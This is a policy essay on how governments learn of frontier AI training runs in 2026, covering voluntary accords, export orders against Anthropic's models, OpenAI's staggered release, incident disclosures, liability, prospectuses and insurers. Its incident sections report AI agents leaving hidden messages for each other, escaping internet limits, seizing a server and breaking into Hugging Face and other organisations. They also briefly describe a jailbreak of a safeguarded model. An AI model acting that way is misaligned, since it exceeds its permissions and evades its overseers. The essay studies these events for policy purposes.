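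The accord may still have some legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its promises, because they are public. Cato also asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", the word used in the accord. The Commission would have little basis to punish a company for not disclosing a training run, because no signatory promised to announce one.

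### Speed, candour and the freedom to leave

The clear advantage of informal arrangements is speed. Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a reporting rule and never finished it, while Trump's agencies wrote their framework in 60 days. The accord's signatories are supposed to have outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. When capabilities change within months, an imperfect agreement this year may well be worth more than a careful rule in three years.

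Voluntary agreements are also easier to revise than statutes. California's legislature wrote 10²⁶ FLOP into law, whereas the director of the NSA can presumably change the cyber threshold as models improve. Cato values this flexibility and thinks it avoids some of the usual problems of prescriptive rules. But officials or companies can weaken an agreement as easily as they can strengthen it, and the public would not know if the NSA's threshold had been raised, because it is classified.

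The more interesting argument is that informal contact encourages candour. A sensible company that receives a formal request from the European Commission, with its warning of fines, will have lawyers review every sentence of the reply and will leave out guesses. An engineer talking to a government tester she has worked with for a year may mention that an early version of the model did something strange and that nobody understands why. That could be the most useful thing the government learns during the run, and no form would have included a question about it. Joint testing also helps each side judge the other's competence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of its Astra model "productive", according to CBS News, though he had little reason to criticise it.

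A company's willingness to be this candid depends on what it expects to happen next. In June 2026 the government used its leverage to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the American scheme amounts to "soft compliance", since a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security. The full title of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, similarly describes a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". This leverage partly answers the complaint that voluntary agreements can't be enforced, at least where officials already know about the model. But it also weakens the case for them, because an engineer who knows that an honest remark could take a product off the market has a reason to keep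 quiet. The British committee's plan for a regulator separate from AISI might help if it let testers hear about problems without having to punish anyone.

The usual objection to voluntary agreements is that any party may leave. A developer that is behind its rivals, or has just seen an alarming result, has the most reason to stop talking to the government, and can do so legally. Newcomers may also never join. Cato, which likes the accord, asks what would happen if a new frontier company declined to follow it, and suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as an industry standard, though that would take time.

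The record since 2023 complicates this reply a little. The formal American rule disappeared on the day Trump took office, while the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of president and three more companies joined. But that rule was an executive order, which is much easier to revoke than a statute. The surviving agreements also provided for access to models that companies were about to sell anyway, and they have not yet been tested by a developer with a strong reason to hide something.

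These advantages apply more to some parts of a notice about a training run than to others. Candour is valuable for early results, worries and guesses, where a company has to decide how much to admit. Reporting the size and start date of a planned run takes very little judgement, and a developer will state them in much the same way whether or not the law requires it. A government could require those two facts and leave the rest of the conversation informal.

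## How informal sharing worked in 2026

Informal sharing faced its hardest test so far in the summer of 2026. In June the Trump administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI around the time of their release, although both companies had already shown the models to officials. Between July and September, several developers disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing, in some cases months earlier.

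### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, the company received an order from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

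Accounts differ on how the restriction ended. S&P Global (2026) describes a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 on June 26, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* also gives June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

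The June 26 letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. So for two weeks, the order may have kept some of the company's researchers away from the model they were supposed to fix. Rozenshtein (2026) warned of this problem on June 15 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

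Officials gave more than one reason for acting. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would deploy the models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, put more weight on a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An unnamed source told Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White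 House had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic accepts that the jailbreak existed but says it was minor. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then tested at least eight other models, several of them much less capable, and reports that all of them could write the same code. Sacks replied that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

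Both could be partly right. Officials might have agreed that this result was harmless and still worried about what else the technique would unlock. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of Mythos's special abilities, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the fix. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings, although Anthropic is the only source for them.

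### Whether earlier notice would have helped Anthropic

In the weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic worked with American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had approved the release. If so, the order reversed an informal approval three days after the release.

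Notifying officials of the training run months earlier would have told them its size and start date, but not about a weakness in safeguards that probably didn't exist yet. Pre-release testing had a much better chance of finding the jailbreak, but either the testers missed the technique or nobody thought it serious enough to delay the launch. The government learned of the jailbreak through Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

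More warning might have given the agencies time to decide beforehand who could restrict a model and on what grounds. Kessler testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review, because the law doesn't require one for an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires one company to apply for export licences. Reddie describes a frenzied process inside the administration after Amazon's information arrived.

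But a few more months would probably not have made much difference. By Anthropic's account, as of June 30 it had been working closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind Trump's June order on advanced AI. This work therefore began around April 21, seven weeks before the release. The company was in touch with the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies. Yet the two sides had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts, or on what happens if they disagree.

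### The staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the government's science policy office asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios calls this the first time the American government had made such a request before a model's release.

OpenAI had agreed by June 24. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about the plan that day, according to The Information. He also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The limited preview of Sol, the most powerful version, began on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to July 9, and Quartz (2026) reports that it followed the administration's approval.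 Some press reports give June 26 as the model's launch date, and others give July 9.

Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. In a memo to employees, Altman described the government as "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company told the government which partners were participating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. All three may describe the same arrangement, since a company in OpenAI's position would probably drop any customer that officials disliked. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

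Informal sharing was most useful to the government in this case. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before June 12 and had let them preview the model's abilities. When officials asked for a delay, OpenAI agreed without an order. Its customers waited 13 days for a new product, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from a user base that it says numbers in the hundreds of millions.

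Earlier notice might have shortened the review of Sol, which lasted about four weeks or more from the first discussions to the public release. If officials had known the approximate finishing date since the previous winter, they could have asked for access sooner, and Lutnick might not have been checking two days before the preview whether all the agencies were satisfied. But part of the delay was unrelated to lack of warning. OpenAI and Axios both explain that the administration was still building its system for evaluating models, which it didn't finish until August.

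### What made the cooperation voluntary

OpenAI called its decision voluntary, but made it while Anthropic's best models were offline by government order. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the route in Trump's June order. This gives companies a strong incentive to cooperate before selling a model, but a much weaker one to mention a model they intend to keep for their own use, because there is no dissemination to limit.

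It is also unclear whether the threat would survive in court. The letter to Anthropic relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the Commerce Department had apparently never used before. Export specialists told Freifeld and Shepardson that export rules do not cover remote access, which is how customers use these models. Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, particularly for a model's weights, but less so for a ban on all foreign use. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, presumably because members thought existing law didn't clearly cover it. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before any court ruled on them.

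Critics object that the government has created an unwritten licensing system. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan report a related worry that officials could favour some companies over others, since there were no published criteria and no appeal. Lutnick's wording added to these concerns when the controls on Fable 5 ended. He announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although no statute requires developers to get approval before release.

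The companies asked for something more predictable. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and OpenAI wants a "repeatable process". In early July, officials were discussing voluntary standards with developers, including benchmarks, timelines and rules on who gets access at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). When its models returned, Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to lend staff and computing power for the tests. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but did not promise to tell them when it planned to train its next model.

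### When developers disclosed their incidents

These negotiations were mainly about customers, and about what foreign spies or criminals might do with a model. On June 27, the day after the Sol preview began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own test environment by AI agents, which are models set up to carry out computer tasks by themselves. A second alert followed on July 5. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of them ran on Sol, which the government had just cleared for general release. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the agencies reviewing the model about either alert.

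The table gives the dates for this incident and four others. "Unknown" means that no date is public or that the available accounts do not establish one.

| Incident (2026) | Date of the event | When the developer knew | When a government was told | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Detected July 19, linked to Hugging Face July 20 | By OpenAI: European officials before July 21, exact date unknown; American officials unknown. By Hugging Face: law enforcement by July 16 | July 16 by Hugging Face, source of attack unknown; July 21 by OpenAI |
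| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Unknown | September 10 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Exact dates unknown; the tests go back to April | Unknown | European officials before July 30, exact date unknown; American officials unknown | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May, exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, exact date unknown |
| OpenAI's agent in a training run | September 20 | By September 25 | Unknown | By September 25 |

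The entries for European officials are based on the Reuters report that both companies informed those officials before going public. The dates of Anthropic's public disclosure and the start of the tests come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Meta also disclosed after July that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the dates are unclear.

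### What OpenAI knew before July 19

OpenAI acted quickly once it had connected its agents to the attack. According to its technical report on the incident, it informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the intrusion on July 11, which makes the response look much slower, but OpenAI did not notice the activity until July 19.

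The state reporting deadlines would not have sped up this announcement even if they had applied. Counted from July 20, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23 and California's 15-day deadline on August 4. OpenAI made the announcement before either date.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. Around May 26 an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on an internal server and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. After the alert on June 27, responders linked the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders shut it down, and the tests resumed on July 7. The report concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

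On July 6, the day after the takeover came to light, OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw the agents had exploited. The security industry has a well-established custom of telling vendors privately about flaws so they can write fixes, but no comparable custom existed for telling a government that a model had escaped its restrictions. The federal government didn't issue its guidance asking developers to do so until October.

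A legal duty might have prompted a report on July 5, but only if it covered events that hadn't yet caused serious harm. California's law mostly doesn't, and the server taken over on July 5 was OpenAI's own. Reporting would also have depended on the leaders responsible for responding to incidents being informed. OpenAI acknowledges that they didn't appreciate the messages between agents or their significance at the time.

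The public learned about these warnings later still. OpenAI first described the agents' messages at a security conference on August 5 and published its technical report on August 26, three months after the first signs. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. OpenAI therefore remains the main source for what it knew in May and June.

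OpenAI's first announcement also needed correcting. On July 21 the company attributed the attack to Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model (OpenAI, 2026), a term that suggested it planned to release the second model. A week later it explained that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. An official who had read only the first announcement might have waited for OpenAI to submit the model for testing before launch.

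### Who tells the government

American law enforcement learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it had reported the intrusion, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company didn't know who was responsible when it did so. For several days, the authorities had a report of a crime by an unidentified AI agent, while OpenAI had the evidence to identify the agent but hadn't yet connected it.

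OpenAI's announcement on July 21 mentions Hugging Face, the software vendor and the company's own safety committee, but it doesn't mention informing any government. That leaves open whether OpenAI spoke to American officials privately, which seems quite likely given how often they had talked about Sol. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by a think tank, observes that what policymakers learn about the incident depends on voluntary disclosure. It suggests that Congress ask OpenAI whether it has rules on when to report such events to a government and whether it followed them. (The Federal Trade Commission and a Senate investigation have since looked into the matter.)

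In the other cases it is harder to say whether anyone was slow to report. The longest precisely dated delay was in the Australian case, where the government heard 84 days after the event. But the developer might have known for most of that time or only discovered the problem in early September. Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing old test runs, so it may have told the public fairly soon after learning of them. Google's disclosure looks worse because a newspaper's questions prompted it, but it is also unknown when Google found out.

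The two possible explanations call for different remedies. If developers discover incidents late, governments should care most about monitoring, and perhaps about outside auditors who can search the records. If developers discover incidents promptly but don't disclose them, requiring reports within days would help a great deal. Anthropic's promise in June to tell officials about jailbreaks and misuse focused on what customers might do with its models, and did not clearly cover what the models might do in its own tests.

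A legal duty without a penalty doesn't guarantee prompt reporting either, as OpenAI's missing report to the European Commission shows. Readers can also easily judge the companies in the table too harshly, because it includes only incidents that developers disclosed.

### OpenAI's training pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to deploy. It announced the pause on August 18. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September.

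The incident of September 20 led to a broader pause. As the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got around a limit on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. The two accounts may not conflict, since OpenAI disclosed both matters in the same few days. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had added sufficient safeguards.

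OpenAI disclosed this incident within about five days, compared with two or three months for some earlier incidents. Developers were watching their agents more closely by September, but one quick disclosure by a company already under investigation is not much evidence that informal sharing had improved lastingly over the summer.

A training pause is one of the few events in this period that would fit into a system of training notices. If OpenAI had filed a plan for its large run, the government could have required it to report the delay and the new start date, and could have asked before August 28 what had changed. In practice, the company decided when to stop and restart.

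### What a training notice would have revealed

A notice limited to a run's size and dates would have revealed none of the five incidents. The American rule proposed in 2024 might have done more, because the Bureau of Industry and Security could have followed each notice with detailed questions about safety and security. If the rule had been in force, and each developer had filed a notice and received the Bureau's questions on July 15, the answers would have been due on August 14. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident 24 days before that deadline, so the rule would not have led to earlier disclosure of that incident.

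It could have helped in the Australian case, since August 14 was 27 days before the government heard, and in Google's, since Google disclosed its incident in September. But the developers would have had to know about the incidents by August 14, and the Bureau would have had to ask whether any model had got into outside systems. An official drafting the questionnaire in 2024 might well not have thought to ask that. A direct duty to report such incidents would be simpler and faster.

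Notice could have added more by alerting officials to OpenAI's research prototype, which did more than Sol to drive the attack. Voluntary testing before release would not normally have covered the prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A duty to notify based on training compute would still have applied if the run was large enough. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the prototype, or whether it built the prototype by adding reinforcement learning to an existing model. If it did build on an existing model, even the European rules might not have required a new notice.

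## Relying on liability, markets and existing agencies

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a great deal in 2026, although no American law required them to announce a training run. Some people conclude that governments don't need a special notice. They argue that a developer that must pay for the harm it causes will be careful without being told to be. Investors and business customers can withhold their money until they learn about the risks, and officials who still have questions can use their existing powers. On this view, a notice would add paperwork and create another record that spies could steal, but give officials little information they could act on.

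Few people defend all of this, but each part had prominent supporters in 2025 and 2026. During the 2025 debate over a federal ban on state AI laws, the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote for LawAI that liability is "the most suitable policy tool" for many of the problems AI raises. He had already argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem", which is that developers impose risks on other people. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, gave an example of what existing law covers in *Where We Are Headed Part II*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. A startup builds a sales agent on a frontier model, a struggling company tells the agent to be more aggressive, and the agent defames some competitors. The competitors can already sue, and Ball writes that "No one, including me, disagrees about this."

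Others stress the cost of new rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks, who calls the safety rules that Anthropic's chief executive wants "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but smaller companies cannot. President Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

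### When liability is enough

Tort law lets people sue over harm that others cause them. Under negligence, its most general form, a developer is liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence with qualifications and expects frontier AI to be governed mostly by tort law until legislators do more.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, provides a standard way to judge whether liability is enough. It compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

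Differences in knowledge usually favour liability, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its own model and safeguards better than any agency does. But the developer's knowledge is incomplete too. *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus conceded that training can produce unexpected abilities, which the company may not discover until people are using the model. The argument from knowledge is also aimed at rules that dictate precautions, whereas a notification requirement leaves that choice to the developer and gives the agency some of the knowledge it lacks.

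The second point is the developer's ability to pay. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, a $500 million precaution would remove that risk, and the developer can pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt.

Expected harm = 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

Expected liability = 1% × $20 billion = $200 million

The precaution costs $500 million and is worth $1 billion to society. It saves the developer only $200 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it and come out $300 million ahead. The developer would have a financial reason to buy the precaution only if it could pay more than $50 billion in damages.

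Some developers could pay for $100 billion in harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion in June 2026, though the company also has enormous bills to pay. But suppose the harm were ten times larger and ten times less likely. Preventing a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm would still be worth $1 billion, but Anthropic would expect to pay only about $131 million. Liability therefore gives even a very rich company a weak incentive to prevent the rarest and worst outcomes. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article on a progressive website, objects more fundamentally that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which no one can do when the harm is to humanity as a whole.

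A 2024 article in the magazine Noema proposes that if courts can't collect after a catastrophe, they should make developers pay for creating uninsurable risks when a related but smaller accident reveals them. In the example, the developer can't pay for $80 billion of the harm, which at a 1% chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of $800 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident. If a court added $8 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by the missing $800 million, and the precaution would be worth buying.

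The break-ins of 2026 look like the kind of minor accident this proposal requires. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and a developer would appeal any award based on such a guess. The proposal also works only if a minor accident happens before a catastrophe.

Shavell's third point, the chance of a lawsuit, can weaken liability further. If victims would succeed in suing only half the time, the developer in the example would expect to pay $100 million instead of $200 million. Victims may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face reported its July break-in without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and it might never have found out if OpenAI hadn't made the connection. Customers face another obstacle. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software companies disclaim liability in the contracts that users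 must accept. In Ball's example of the sales agent, the defamed competitors signed no such contract, but they would still have to establish whether the startup, its customer or the model's developer was at fault.

Liability is in principle cheaper to administer than notification, because courts act only when someone sues, while every covered developer must file a notice. But the cost of a notice is tiny compared with the harm at stake. At $500 an hour, a notice that took 1,000 hours, the higher of the earlier estimates, would cost $500,000. It would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the $100 billion harm by five in a million. Whether it achieved that reduction would depend on how officials used it.

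Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and some injurers escape suit or can't pay. In a 1983 working version of the first paper, Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

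All of this concerns precautions, and a developer can take excellent precautions without telling the government anything. Fear of lawsuits may even discourage it from volunteering information, because a candid memo to an agency could later become evidence against the company.

### What lawsuits can reveal before a run

Governments can also learn about training runs from people and from institutions created for other purposes. The table shows what each could reveal about a run before it starts.

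| Source of information | What it can reveal about a future run | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over past harm | Internal documents that a court makes the developer produce | After harm |
| Lawsuits to stop development | The developer's plans, if the case gets far enough | Before training, in principle |
| Securities filings | Computing contracts, delays and general risks | Sometimes before training |
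| Insurers | Answers to an insurer's private questions | Before training, if the insurer asks |
| FTC and Senate inquiries | Whatever the investigators request | At any stage, for companies they know |
| Export controls | Details of a model whose export the government restricts | Usually after training |
| Whistleblowers and leaks | Anything that employees know and choose to disclose | At any stage, unpredictably |
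| Observation of data centres | Location, power and approximate number of chips | Often before training |

Most lawsuits against developers concern products already in use. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes seven cases in which victims and their families sued OpenAI over psychological harm they blamed on ChatGPT. Such cases may make the company more careful with its next model, but officials would not learn from them that a new model is coming.

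Several plaintiffs have since tried to use the courts before harm occurs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October eight states sought an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure they were aligned with human values. On November 12 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying any new models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

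A judge who took up one of these requests would need to know what the companies planned to train, so the case could reveal those plans before a run. But plaintiffs can sue only developers they know about, and they need grounds to sue. The nonprofits claim that the threat from AI has already made them divert resources from other work, but the companies will probably dispute that this gives the nonprofits grounds. Courts are also slow. Florida's request had been pending for at least six weeks when the nonprofits sued, about half the length of the hypothetical run.

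### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks. The company warns investors that AI's contribution to research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Officials could learn from this warning that the company takes the problem seriously, but not which model might cause it.

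The sections on computing are more useful. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion renting chips from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Payments were to reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

At the $1.80 per chip-hour assumed for the hypothetical run, $3.1 billion would rent about 2.4 million chips for a month, or about 24 times as many as the run uses. If those chips worked on nothing else, they could finish the hypothetical run in less than four days. This comparison is rough because the real contract may cover faster and more expensive chips. An official who did this calculation in October would have known that Anthropic could soon do a very large training run, but not whether it planned to use the chips for training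 or for serving customers. SpaceXAI, a competitor, knew about this capacity before the public did.

Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the next training run would be delayed but gave no schedule. Amodei announced the new start date only in his essay of November 30. By then the company had been public for two weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Securities law exists to inform investors, who mainly want to know whether a company will make money, so this isn't necessarily a failure of the law. The $375 million in computing for the hypothetical run equals about 2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, so the company might reasonably decide that one such run doesn't need its own disclosure. The same run would matter even less to Alphabet, Google's much larger parent company. A privately funded startup doesn't have to file a public prospectus.

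The SEC can ask a company for more information before it lists its shares. SEC staff review confidential drafts, and Anthropic submitted its first on June 1, nearly five months before its public filing in October. But even the financial information arrived late. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found that the table of contractual obligations was blank in five confidential amendments and in the October filing. The company completed the table on November 2, showing a total of $895.4 billion.

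Obligations on this scale could also make a public company reluctant to delay a run. The draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day of the essay, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind its delay.

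### Pressure from recruits, customers and insurers

Amodei thinks market pressure can improve safety even without a law. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. A developer that announced its training plans might push others to follow, but only if recruits and customers cared about the announcements, and a start date is a much less obvious attraction than a safer product. Competition can also spread irresponsible practices, which GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* warns might have "a contagion effect" on other companies.

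Insurers have a more direct interest in what a developer is planning, because they may have to pay if it goes wrong. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that won't describe its next run, or charge less if the company delays training until its security improves. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* explains that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Under a similar policy for training runs, declaring a run would amount to private notice, and a developer that failed to declare one would lose its cover.

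Insurers are mostly moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI from general liability policies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in late 2025, which would pay for 0.3% of the harm in the example.

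Anthropic states in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophe (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The market could still grow. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares it to the early cyber insurance market, where exclusions came first and dedicated policies followed. But an insurer that learned of a developer's worrying plan would normally keep it confidential, so the government would benefit only if the insurer changed the developer's behaviour.

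### Inquiries by the FTC and the Senate

Federal investigators can ask about future training without a new law. On September 30, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the agency didn't need to wait for a public disaster.

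Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer specific questions in writing without first accusing them of breaking the law. The FTC could ask each major developer to list the training runs it plans for the next six months. The Commerce Department could do much the same through another survey under the Defense Production Act. Together these powers are the best evidence for the view that existing agencies can handle notification.

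Their weakness is that officials have to know whom to ask, think of the right question and keep asking it. If the FTC sent its questions in February and the hypothetical developer settled on its plan in March, a truthful reply could omit the run. The agency could demand regular updates, but that would be close to a notification rule. FTC investigations are also normally confidential, so outsiders don't know whether this one covers future training.

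Senate inquiries can make more of the answers public. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened one into OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a hearing may reveal things a company would not put in a prospectus. But senators choose their subjects, and the Democratic victory in November will change who chairs the committees in January. Senators investigating one company's past incident also have no particular reason to ask what a different company will train next year.

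The Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic in June restricted a finished model, so it gave officials no warning of the training run. Similar controls on model weights could reveal a plan to send the weights abroad, but a developer that trains and uses its model in the United States may have nothing to export.

### Leaks and satellite images

Employees know about a training run before any outsider does. In November 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in Axios that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. They wrote that Amodei had confirmed part of this. Leaks can therefore reveal problems with unreleased models, including ones that a company has no plans to sell. But leaks depend on employees who are willing to risk their careers, and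 California's whistleblower protections would rarely cover someone who disclosed a run's start date.

Outsiders can see a large data centre long before its chips start running. Researchers at groups such as Epoch AI track building work with satellite images and construction permits, and can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Electricity companies also learn of the plans early, because a large new user needs a grid connection. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 federal energy regulators ordered all six regional grid operators under their jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting such users.

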